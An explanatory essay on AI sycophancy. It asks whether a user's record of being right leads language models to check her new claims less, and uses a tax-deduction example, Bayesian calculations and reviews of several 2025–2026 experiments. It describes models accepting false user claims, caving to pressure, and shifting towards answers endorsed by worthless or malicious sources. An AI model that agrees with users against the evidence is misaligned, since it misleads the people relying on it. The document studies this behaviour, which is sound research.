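# Whether a User's Record of Being Right Makes AI Models Check New Claims Less

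## The question and the terms it needs

A chat assistant built on a language model answers each message based on the whole conversation so far, including any sign of how often the user has been right. Most people treat a colleague's record of being right as evidence and check that colleague's new claims less closely. Whether language models do the same with their users, and accept weak claims as a result, is a question about sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to side with a user more than the evidence warrants.

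Suppose a freelance designer asks an assistant to build a spreadsheet of her business expenses for her 2025 US tax return. She finds three mistakes. The total leaves out the last row, a train ticket appears twice, and one date has the wrong year. The assistant checks each cell, confirms the mistake, and fixes it. Then she writes, "Business lunches are fully deductible, so take the 50% out of the meals formula." She gives no source. The meals column totals $3,000.

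Her rule is wrong. *Publication 463*, a guide to travel and meal expenses from the IRS, the US tax agency, generally limits the deduction for business meals to half their cost, so she can deduct $1,500. The mistake is easy to make because Congress temporarily allowed a 100% deduction for certain business meals. The IRS reminds readers in a January 2026 draft of the guide that this has expired.

The model should tell her about the limit, leave the formula alone and ask whether an exception applies to her. One exception covers an independent contractor whose client reimburses the meals and receives adequate records of them. If the designer had written that her client pays her back for lunches and keeps the receipts, the model would have had a good reason to change the formula. That would have been warranted updating, which means changing an answer because the information supplied justifies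 the change. Her actual message supplies no such information, and the only evidence in its favor is that she was right three times about other things.

The model might instead delete the 50% and reply that she is right again. Her message makes this more likely because the false rule is part of an instruction. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much 18 models' expressed support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent view of it. A score of 20 means that the model's answers move about a fifth as far as the user's stance. In conversation, current flagship models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model's score rose, and the flagships scored between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The test included only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. None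 of its users had a history of being right, so the scores don't show what effect three good catches would have.

### Why earlier turns affect later answers

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The designer's messages change the model's input but not its weights. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, and compares it to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. At each turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far plus the new message. Changing the weights would require a process such as fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which Anthropic's *Glossary* lists separately.

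When the message about lunches comes in, the model computes its reply from a text in which the user has corrected three mistakes and the model has confirmed each time that she was right. The same message typed into a new chat is a different input and may get a different answer. Researchers use the new chat for comparison and call it a no-history baseline, meaning the same model on the same task with no record of earlier rounds. The message about lunches is the target claim, the claim on which they test the model once the record is in place.

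Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a context window of one million tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, for Claude Fable 5.2, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A user's record could therefore cover months of work. When a conversation outgrows the window, an Anthropic feature can replace the early turns with a summary. The summary might keep the fact that the user caught three errors but lose what the errors were, so the model would have trouble judging whether that record is relevant to a new claim about, say, tax law.

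### Sycophancy and deference

Researchers have used the word sycophancy for different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they frame a request for advice. In all of these, the model gives the user's claim or wishes more weight than the evidence warrants. This sense fits the case of the designer's lunches.

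Agreement alone does not show sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, and measures it by asking the same question with the user's opinion stated and with it neutralised. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) also counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If a model also says that business lunches are fully deductible when asked plainly in a fresh chat, its knowledge of tax law is out of date, and the designer's influence did not cause the error.

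In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it. The outcome doesn't settle whether a model gave a claim too much weight, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. By their standard, a model that rewrote the formula just because the designer said so would have erred even if an obscure exception later turned out to apply to her.

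Deference is a broader and more neutral term. It means moving towards an answer because a user, a textbook, a search tool, another AI system or some other source asserted it. Deferring is often the right thing to do. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how the content of a user's follow-up message affected small open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on short factual questions. When the message only agreed with the model or asked it to answer again, the models corrected almost none of their wrong answers. They corrected at least four times as many when the message contained the correct answer, and they changed many correct answers to wrong ones when it contained a plausible wrong answer. A message that said only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without moving them towards any particular alternative. The designer's message names an answer, "fully deductible", and naming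 an answer had the largest effect on these models.

One known source of the tendency is training on human preferences, which rewards agreement to some degree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophantic behaviour in five assistants of that period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for use in training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

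Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) later proved, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that optimising a model against a learned reward increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. For a given reward advantage, the increase scales with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agreed before this training. The increase is therefore largest when the model was about equally likely to agree or disagree, as it might be about a tax rule that changed recently, and smallest when it was already sure of its answer. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 and blamed its sycophancy partly on giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

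### Three ways to arrive at "you're right"

Suppose the model does delete the 50%. The designer sees only that it agreed with her. The model may now rate her claim as more probable, may have checked it less, or may be producing what will please her. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which observations would point to each one.

A changed estimate is the easiest of these to justify, because someone who has been right three times is somewhat more likely to be right again, and we can use probability theory to calculate roughly how much more. To measure the change, an experimenter removes any opportunity to check, asks for the answer alone, and compares the probability the model gives it with the no-history baseline. The usual measure is the log-odds shift, the change in log(p/(1 − p)) when someone endorses the answer. A move from 95% to 99% takes much more evidence to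 justify than one from 50% to 55%, so its log-odds shift is much larger (about 1.65, compared with about 0.2).

"The probability the model gives" is hard to measure because different measures can disagree. Tran tracked four through the same conversations: the confidence the model stated, the likelihood of the words in its answer, a statistical readout of its internal activations, and the probability it gave to "true" when grading its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy was flat or rising, while the likelihood of the answer's words often rose on the same turns. The probability from self-grading barely changed unless the user pushed a wrong answer. Researchers who find that a user's track record raises a model's estimate of a claim therefore need to specify which measure rose, and the finding is more convincing if several did.

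Checking a claim means testing it independently, by re-deriving it, looking it up or paying for a test. A model could check the designer's first three corrections by glancing at the cells, but checking her tax rule requires opening the IRS guide. The model could assign the rule the same probability of being true as it would in a new chat and still skip the lookup. Measuring a drop in checking therefore requires counting the effort spent on the target claim (lookups, tool calls or purchased tests) with and without the record.

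Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a game around such a count. Four AI agents must find a four-part password, and each knows the solution to one part. An agent can check another agent's solution by paying a coin to see the puzzle and solving it independently. An agent that offers a wrong password dies, and if nobody offers one, an agent dies at random, so both carelessness and endless caution can lead to a death. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a scripted teammate whose reliability Chen controls. Chen compares the model's behavior with that of the same model playing without any memory of earlier games. This baseline is necessary because models differ greatly in how much they check without any history. Gemini 2.5 Flash bought about six checks a game and GPT-5.4-mini about two. The track record in this game belongs to a teammate, and no user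 takes part.

A model that raises its estimate that a claim is true will often also check the claim less, since a check is less useful when the speaker is probably right. Chen accepts that the drop in checking may partly be the model updating on the teammate's reliability, and makes no claim about internal beliefs. But a model might rate the designer's rule as more likely than before and still look it up, because a wrong tax return is expensive. If a model is forced to do the lookup after agreeing, and then restores the 50%, this shows that checking would have prevented the error. It does not show that the model's estimate had not risen, because a plain statement from the tax agency should overturn a raised estimate too.

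A model that agrees in order to win the user's approval should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. In both, the instructions said that the score depended on factual correctness alone. To make sure that the models registered who would read the answer, the experimenters added a side decision in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply. They found little such difference in agreement between the two conditions. However, preference training might leave a model with a habit of agreeing regardless of who reads the answer, and this design would not detect such a habit because hiding the answer from the user would not stop it.

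*BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of false theorems, tested whether models that set about proving a false statement had taken it to be true by asking one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. An experimenter could do the same with a copy of the designer's conversation, asking for a note explaining that only half the cost of lunches is deductible. If the model writes that note just as readily, its first reply probably didn't depend on its estimate of the rule. That would suggest compliance with the request, which is close to pleasing but could also be plain instruction-following.

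Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help in detecting sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) labelled the reasoning and final answers of models that handle both images and text, and found that the two were nearly always either both sycophantic or both sound. The average gap between them was 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% under repeated pressure. Models rarely state the correct rule in their reasoning and then give way to the user in the answer, so a transcript will seldom reveal a model that "knows better".

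### Whose record, and how it reaches the model

A track record is information in the context, whether shown or stated, about how often a speaker has been right. Experiments differ in how they supply this information and whose record it is, and the designer's case is only one of the combinations.

| Whose record | Stated record | Shown record |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A note in the context: this user's corrections have been right nine times in ten | The designer's three correct fixes |
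| A peer, such as another AI agent | A note that agent D was right in nine of ten games | The earlier games with the scripted teammate in Chen |
| A named source | A source "correct 90% of the time", in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad | A lookup tool whose earlier results all matched the receipts |

A stated record is a description that gives the model a figure for how often the user has been right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used 20%, 50% and 90%. This is convenient, but the model must rely on whoever supplied the figure. If the designer herself wrote that she is always right about these things, that would be one more unsupported claim.

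A shown record is one that the model must infer from earlier rounds or turns. It is harder to fake, but it is usually short and tends to include a record of the model's own errors. The assistant built the spreadsheet, so each time the designer was right, the assistant had been wrong. If it later gives way to her on lunches, the cause may be its own errors as much as her record of being right. In Chen's game, no agent is told directly that the teammate's answer was wrong. Agents must infer this from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that relied on the answer, and only a summary carries over from one game to the next.

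The user differs from the other speakers in ways that bear on every result. She makes the claim, gives the instructions and reads the answer, and people in her position supplied the ratings that taught models to agree. A textbook or a peer in a game only makes claims. Most of the closest experiments vary the record of a peer or a named source. When a model stops checking a reliable teammate, the teammate's record has had that effect without a user to please, so a user's record could plausibly have it too. Only an experiment on users' own records can measure how large the effect would be for a user, whose wishes the model also has to serve.

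## How much a track record should count

A model that moves towards the designer's answer after three good catches has made a mistake only if it moves too far. Probability theory provides a standard for how far three catches, or ten, should move it, and the arithmetic is the same whether the claim comes from a user, another AI agent or a textbook. Sources differ in their motives and in how they got their records, which are reasons to discount some records more than others.

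### From a record to a multiplier

How strongly someone's word supports a claim depends on how often they would assert it if it were true and how often they would assert it if it were false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain this with a new pregnancy test. The maker tries it on many women, some pregnant and some not, and records how often it comes out positive in each group. The rate among pregnant women divided by the rate among the others is the likelihood ratio. The odds of pregnancy after a positive test are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. If the test came out positive equally often in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the test would be useless.

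A speaker can replace the test. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, give the ratio for a multiple-choice question with four options. Their source picks the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options, each equally likely. Suppose it endorses option B.

1. If B is correct, the source endorses it with probability r.
2. If B is wrong, the source endorses it only by making an error, which has probability 1 − r, and by landing on B out of three wrong options. The probability of both is (1 − r)/3.
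3. The likelihood ratio is r divided by (1 − r)/3, which equals 3r/(1 − r).
4. If the model gave B the probability p before the endorsement, the odds of B should go from p/(1 − p) to p/(1 − p) × 3r/(1 − r).

The endorsement should therefore multiply the option's odds by 3r/(1 − r), a log-odds shift of log(3r/(1 − r)), whatever the value of p. Guo and colleagues take p from the answers a model gives when nobody endorses an option. At r = 25% the multiplier is 1, so the endorsement should change nothing, because a source guessing among four options would be right that often. The small open models they tested moved towards the endorsed option even then. Below 25% the endorsement should count against the option. At 90% the multiplier is 27.

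A stated record gives the model a value for r, but with a shown record the model has to estimate r from a count. The usual method starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior) and then updates on each result. After k right answers out of n, the expected accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For ten out of ten this is 11/12, or about 92%, and the multiplier is 3 × (11/12) ÷ (1/12) = 33. Taking the count at face value would instead give an accuracy of 100% and an infinite multiplier, which would absurdly require the model to accept whatever the speaker said next.

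The last three columns below give the probability the model should assign to a claim after the endorsement, if it assigned 1%, 10% or 25% before.

| Record | Expected accuracy | Multiplier | From 1% | From 10% | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3 | 3% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 right out of 3 | 4/5 | 12 | 11% | 57% | 80% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 5/6 | 15 | 13% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 11/12 | 33 | 25% | 79% | 92% |

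One mistake in ten cuts the multiplier by more than half. In the top row, a stranger's word triples the odds because, under the uniform prior, we expect a stranger to be right half the time, while a guesser is right 25% of the time.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a stranger deserves that much credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) discusses when, if ever, a speaker's word alone can justify a belief. Reductionists hold that trust in testimony needs support from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony can justify belief without that support. One of them, Tyler Burge, argues that a hearer may accept whatever a speaker presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks we can decide whom to believe without settling this dispute,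 because on either view evidence about the speaker can strengthen or destroy the hearer's justification. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a man describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the man, but loses it on seeing that he is wearing a blindfold. For a language model, the dispute mainly affects the top row of the table. Burge's principle would not require the assistant to accept the designer's rule about lunches, because the assistant's knowledge of tax law is a stronger reason not to.

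### Open questions and firm beliefs

When the model has no idea and gives each of the four options 25%, a record of ten successes raises the endorsed option to 92%. When the model gives the claim 1%, the same record raises it only to 25%. A good record should therefore be enough to settle an open question, but not to override strong evidence against a claim. If the assistant would give the lunch rule a probability of 1% in a new chat, the designer's three catches could raise it to 11% at most, and the assistant should still tell her about the 50% limit.

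*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) describes how people handle conflicts between what they are told and what they already believe. If you guess from Gil's looks that he is in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your guess, because it was weak and he knows his own age. If a drunk stranger says that a white elephant is standing nearby, you ignore him. The choice is harder when you trust both the speaker and your own belief. In another example, you think Gil is a doctor, but Lucy, whom you trust, says he is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you must either doubt Lucy or give up the belief that he is a doctor.

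In the Bayesian calculation, when a speaker who has been right ten times out of ten endorses a claim the model considered 1% likely, the claim's probability rises to 25% and the speaker's expected accuracy falls from 92% to about 87%. If the model had started at 25%, her expected accuracy would not change, because her answer would be no more surprising than any other. A model that meets an implausible claim from a reliable user should therefore trust that user's next claim slightly less, even if it never finds out who was right.

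People do something similar without prompting. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 416 participants read short texts where a speaker made a claim that was hard to judge. In one, a nurse said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Some participants had first read the nurse recommending plenty to drink for a severe cough, and others had read him recommending valium. On a scale from 0 to 10, people found the later claims about 0.6 points more convincing when the speaker's earlier claim was expected than when it was unexpected. Compared with making no earlier claim, however, an expected claim raised the rating by only 0.09 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, while an unexpected one lowered it by 0.56, a suggestive but inconclusive drop. One sensible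 claim added little to the speaker's credibility, which is about right because most people could give the same advice about a cough.

### When a check is worth its cost

A model can often look the answer up. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but causes a loss c, for example in time or compute, and acting on a wrong answer causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected loss is the probability of error times L, so the model should check when that product is greater than c. On an open question that a speaker with ten successes has answered, the probability of error is 1/12, so the model should check whenever L is more than 12 times c.

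Under this rule, an inexpensive check is often worth making even when an error is unlikely. If correcting a wrong tax return would cost the designer $300, a check is worth up to $25 even at a 1 in 12 chance of error, and opening the IRS guide costs an assistant far less than that. A user's record can justify skipping a check that is slow or expensive, or one that guards against a trivial loss, but it can rarely justify skipping a quick lookup when real money depends on it.

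A better record should sometimes lead to more checking. The relevant probability of error is for the answer the model would act on without checking. On an open question, an option endorsed by a user with no record has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the model should check when the loss exceeds 2c. If the user has been right ten times out of ten, that threshold rises to 12c, and the model can reasonably check less. Now suppose the model gave a claim a 1% chance of being true, and that wrongly rejecting it would cause the same loss as wrongly accepting it. If a user with no record makes the claim, its probability rises to 3%, and the model keeps its own answer and should check only when the loss exceeds 34c. If the user has been right ten times out of ten, the probability rises to 25% and the threshold falls to 4c. When a reliable user contradicts something the model was sure of, the model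 has good reason to look again, and it would be wrong both to skip the check and to agree.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners. Each scenario specifies the partners' reliability and the cost of every action and outcome, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. Chu and Huang point out that reliable work may still need checking when an error would be severe, and that checking unreliable work is pointless when no result could change what the model does next. In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. The test would give the team some information but reduce the expected loss by only 0.046, so the team should skip it.

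Few checks are perfect. One that catches only half of all errors (and raises no false alarms) is worth half as much as a perfect one, so on the open question the loss would have to exceed 24c to justify checking. But a check also gives the model information about the speaker. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, which run for three stages, the best action at each stage depends partly on what its result would reveal for the later ones. If a user is going to make fifty more claims, an early check is more valuable than the simple rule implies because it helps the model decide how carefully to treat the rest.

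### What weakens a record

The multiplier of 33 applies only if the earlier claims were a fair sample of the kind of claim the speaker is making now, and often they aren't.

Being right about easy claims is weak evidence that a user will be right about hard ones. Suppose that half of all users are experts who get 95% of hard questions right, and the other half are laypeople who get 40% right, while both groups get 99% of easy questions right. After ten correct answers to easy questions, a user is still equally likely to be an expert or a layperson, so her expected accuracy on a hard question is still 67.5% and the multiplier is about 6. After ten correct answers to hard questions, the odds that she is an expert would be more than 5,000 to 1, and the multiplier would be about 57. A note that the user has been right ten times out of ten doesn't show whether the questions were easy or hard.

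A track record should also count for more when the answers were harder to guess. Goldman observes that someone might answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, but a doctor who picks the right drug from tens of thousands has almost certainly used real knowledge. The chance of guessing all ten answers correctly is about 1 in 1,000 for yes-or-no questions and about 1 in 1,000,000 for questions with four options.

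Short records depend a lot on luck, even when nobody is guessing. The philosopher Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin, predicts the next result, and can see how well everybody has predicted so far. When the scientists gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records, their estimates were less accurate on average than if they had ignored one another. Some of the early leaders had only been lucky, and other scientists adopted their errors. When everyone waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Much of the loss in accuracy came from many scientists following the same few leaders, which cannot happen between one user and one assistant. But an assistant that has seen only a handful of a user's results still cannot tell whether the user is skilled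 or lucky.

A record counts for less when the subject changes, and how much less depends on what the two subjects share. The designer's catches show that she reads her spreadsheet carefully, and perhaps that she is careful in general, but they involve no tax law. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a partner's results on one type of job carry no information about another type. Most cases lie between that extreme and full transfer. Suppose a user has ten successes out of ten, and a model thinks it equally likely that her skill carries over to the new subject and that she is no better there than a stranger. Her expected accuracy is then halfway between 11/12 and 1/2, about 71%, and the multiplier drops from 33 to about 7. Sperber and colleagues note that adjusting trust to the topic and the occasion takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression that someone is trustworthy.

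Speakers also choose when to speak and what to say. Someone who corrects the assistant only when she is certain will build up an excellent record, but it will overstate her accuracy when she offers a hunch. Huang mentions the reverse case of an expert who looks worse than she is because she takes on only very difficult questions or shares mainly controversial opinions. Motives matter too. Sperber and colleagues require a reliable informant to be both competent and benevolent, and give the example of Joan, whom you can trust on Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. An interest can have such an effect without anyone lying. One of the designer's corrections removed a duplicate train ticket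 and so reduced her deductions, which is some evidence of her honesty. But the lunch rule would save her money, so she has more reason to want it to be true than she had with the wrong date. A dishonest user could also make a series of true, trivial corrections to get a false claim accepted later.

The formula for the multiplier also treats every wrong option as equally likely, but real errors cluster. The expired 100% deduction, for example, makes one wrong answer about business lunches much more common than the others. If nine out of ten people who get the lunch rule wrong believe that lunches are fully deductible, the multiplier for ten successes falls from 33 to about 12. The calculation also treats the user's endorsement as new evidence. If she read her rule on a web page that was in the model's training data, her endorsement partly repeats evidence that the model has already counted.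 Goldman raises this problem for adding up expert opinions, because people in the same field often get their views from the same third party.

### Successes that consist only of agreement

All the calculations so far depend on knowing which earlier claims were right. Hahn and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding out. An outcome-based estimate compares what the source said with what turned out to be true, as the maker of the pregnancy test does, and becomes more accurate as the comparisons accumulate. An expectation-based estimate compares what the source said with what the hearer already believes, and raises or lowers trust accordingly. The second method is available far more often, and some philosophers have defended it as rational, but it lets a speaker gain trust by sharing the hearer's mistakes.

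In simulations, Hahn and colleagues compared agents who adjusted their trust by the expectation-based method with agents who always assumed their sources were right 66% of the time. The two groups differed little in average accuracy. But when agents received evidence from the world and never talked to each other, only those who adjusted their trust polarised. Some of them ended up nearly certain that a claim was true, and others nearly certain that it was false. Agents who leaned the wrong way early on came to distrust the evidence that could have corrected them.

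A conversation with an assistant can produce a record of this second kind without anyone noticing. Suppose a user makes ten claims, and the model tells her she is right each time without checking. The context now contains ten apparent successes. If the model agreed because the claims fitten what it already believed, those successes are weak evidence of her accuracy in general and no evidence of her accuracy on points where she and the model would disagree. If the model would have agreed with anything she said, the successes are no evidence of her accuracy, and her next claim should get the multiplier of 3 that a stranger's would get, not 33.

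The designer's record is better than that, because the assistant opened the cells. Goldman's account of how a layperson can verify an expert's record fits her case. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens. Similarly, the assistant had overlooked the missing row, but could see for itself that the total was wrong once she pointed it out. A user's successes count in full when something other than the model's opinion has confirmed them, such as a cell, a receipt or a program that now runs.

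### The cost of ignoring a good record

A model would also be wrong to ignore track records and judge each claim on its own, despite the many reasons to discount them. On an open four-way question, a model that ignored a speaker who had earned a multiplier of 33 would have a 25% chance of being right, when it could have had 92%. Chu and Huang point out that research on automation has long recognised both hazards, relying too much on a system and failing to use one that works. Sperber and colleagues argue that the opposite of vigilance is blind trust, not trust itself. They give the example of walking through a crowd, where we can trust other people not to walk into us because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

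Checking every claim isn't a solution either, because some checks take more time than they save and a model has no way to verify much of what users know. Suppose the designer photographs a smudged receipt that could read $13, $18, $43 or $48, and tells the assistant that it is $48. Her three catches were all about entries like this one, so they deserve close to full weight, and her answer has a probability of 80% in the table. An error would change her deductions by at most $35. The assistant should enter $48, because sending her to find the bank statement would waste her time.

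## What models do when told how reliable a source is

The simplest way to test whether a model gives a track record the right weight is to state the record as a number and compare the model's response with the multiplier that number implies. The experiments that state an accuracy do so for an outside source, such as a predictor or forecaster, and never for the user, though some compare a user's bare opinion with what other sources say.

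### Frontier models and stated accuracy

Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly, then asked them again with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most likely. One version of the sentence attributed the answer to an independent source "that is correct 90% of the time", and others gave 50% or 20%. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. This also happened when the claim was presented as a challenge after a model had already answered correctly.

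Models may have been justified in adopting some of these wrong answers. Suppose a question has ten options and a source is right with probability r, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong options. Its endorsement should multiply the odds of the endorsed answer by 9r/(1 − r), which is 2.25 at 20% accuracy, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the endorsed one 3%, the endorsement should raise that 3% to about 6.5% for the 20% source, 22% for the 50% source and 71% for the 90% source. The model should therefore switch only for the 90% source. But if half of that source's errors fall on this one tempting option, the multiplier is only 18, the probability rises to 36%, and the model should keep its own answer. Adopting a 20% source's answer is much harder to defend, because the model would need to have been nearly undecided beforehand.

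### The user compared with other sources

In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues left out the percentages and varied who endorsed the wrong answer. Models adopted that answer far more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or several sources in agreement than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. They adopted it less often still when the user passed on a friend's or stranger's opinion. Neither the user nor the friend offered any evidence, so the models gave the user's opinion some extra weight just because it was the user's. Models also followed a wrong answer very often when it came from a lookup tool they had called themselves, and most followed it nearly as often when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. The designer's claim about lunches might therefore have been much more persuasive if she had said she had looked it up,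 even though the assistant could not have seen the result.

The experimenters also wrote prompts in which the user and another source each endorsed a different wrong answer. They swapped the answers between the two so that neither source benefited from having the more appealing one. When models abandoned their own answer, they usually chose the one from the source presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. The prompts gave the user no track record. Models might side with her more often if told she was right 90% of the time, but the experiment did not test this.

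When only a private grader could see the answer, the models agreed with the user about as much as before. They had not simply overlooked who would read it, because they could use that information in a side decision where it affected their points. The experimenters also asked them who would see the reply and what would determine the score. In some versions of the side decision, the option with guaranteed points was better whoever read the reply, to catch any model that simply chose the other option whenever the user was watching.

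The four models differed greatly in how readily they adopted someone else's answer. In a comparison where half the endorsed answers were right and half were wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most answers from experts, textbooks and tools, including those that would have fixed its mistakes. Prompts that made models defer less to users also made them more likely to reject such corrections.

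### A source that is never right

The lowest accuracy in these prompts, 20%, is twice what guessing would achieve on a question with ten options, so the experiment cannot show whether deference disappears when a source is worthless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo and colleagues tested accuracies down to zero. They used three much smaller models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, with about two to three billion parameters each. Because the models were small, they could ask each question hundreds of times and measure changes in an answer's probability even when the most common answer stayed the same.

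The questions came from MMLU, an easier four-option relative of MMLU-Pro. The experimenters chose one option per question, without regard to whether it was correct, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B). What do you think?" In other versions the professor became "my friend" or "my dog". All three sources raised the endorsed option. For options with a probability between 10% and 90% beforehand, the average log-odds shift was roughly the same wherever the option started. The results fit a simple formula:

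log-odds with the hint = log-odds without it + α + η

Here α depends only on the source. η depends only on the question and the endorsed option, and it averages about zero. The relative probabilities of the other options hardly change.

Bayes' rule also prescribes a constant shift for a given source, so the models responded in the right form, but the shifts were too large. A dog's opinion produced an average shift of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8. A source would have to be right 79% or 73% of the time to justify shifts of that size. In Qwen, a hint from the dog would typically raise an option from 10% to 55%. The friend had almost the same effect as the dog, and the professor had a larger one (3.86 and 3.42). Questions on which the dog's opinion shifted a model a lot were usually ones on which the friend's did too, with correlations between 0.78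 and 0.89, so the question and the option accounted for much of the variation in the size of the shift.

The experimenters then replaced these characters with a predictor. They told Qwen and Gemma its accuracy, r, and that its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. The table compares the correct shift, log(3r/(1 − r)), with the average shifts they measured.

| Stated accuracy | Correct log-odds shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
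|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rule the option out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% (guessing) | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | accept the option | +4.41 | +2.10 |

When the predictor was never right, its endorsement should have eliminated the option. Qwen still chose the endorsed option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, compared with 49% for both when nobody endorsed anything. As the predictor's accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift toward the endorsed option should have risen by 5.89, but it rose by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Gemma gave too much weight to bad predictors and too little to good ones. Qwen's shift at 95% was almost exactly right, so a test of only highly accurate sources would have suggested that Qwen weighed reliability well.

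Merely mentioning an option does not explain the rise, because an option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma when the professor said it was *not* the answer. Both models could move away from an option when told it was wrong, but they did not infer that they should also do so when a predictor that is nearly always wrong endorsed it. They came closer to the right response when the hint was attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", which cut the average shift to 0.44 in both models. That shift was far smaller than the one from the dog's hint, but it was still towards the option the malicious actor suggested. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction to follow.

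### Uncertain answers give way more easily

A model's flip rate is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons when someone disagrees. The same shift in confidence overturns uncertain answers much more often than firm ones, so a model can have a high flip rate either because it defers a lot or because it was unsure of its answers.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, separated the two in seven models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about medicine, economics and business. They asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and measured how much the answers varied. They then had the model choose among four options, offered it a fifth that was always wrong, and asked it to keep its answer or switch. On the economics questions, the models switched 10% of the time on average when their earlier answers had all agreed and 38% when they had not. The figures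 were 7% and 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 5.5% and 22% for GPT-5.4. Uncertainty had less effect on the medical questions, where the models often switched even when their earlier answers had all agreed.

Guo, Yan and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches away from an answer it had given every time. The term may be too strong, because in the main experiment the user only asked the model to consider another option and never said that option was right. A hundred identical answers also don't prove that the model is certain, since a model that answers differently 1% of the time could easily produce them.

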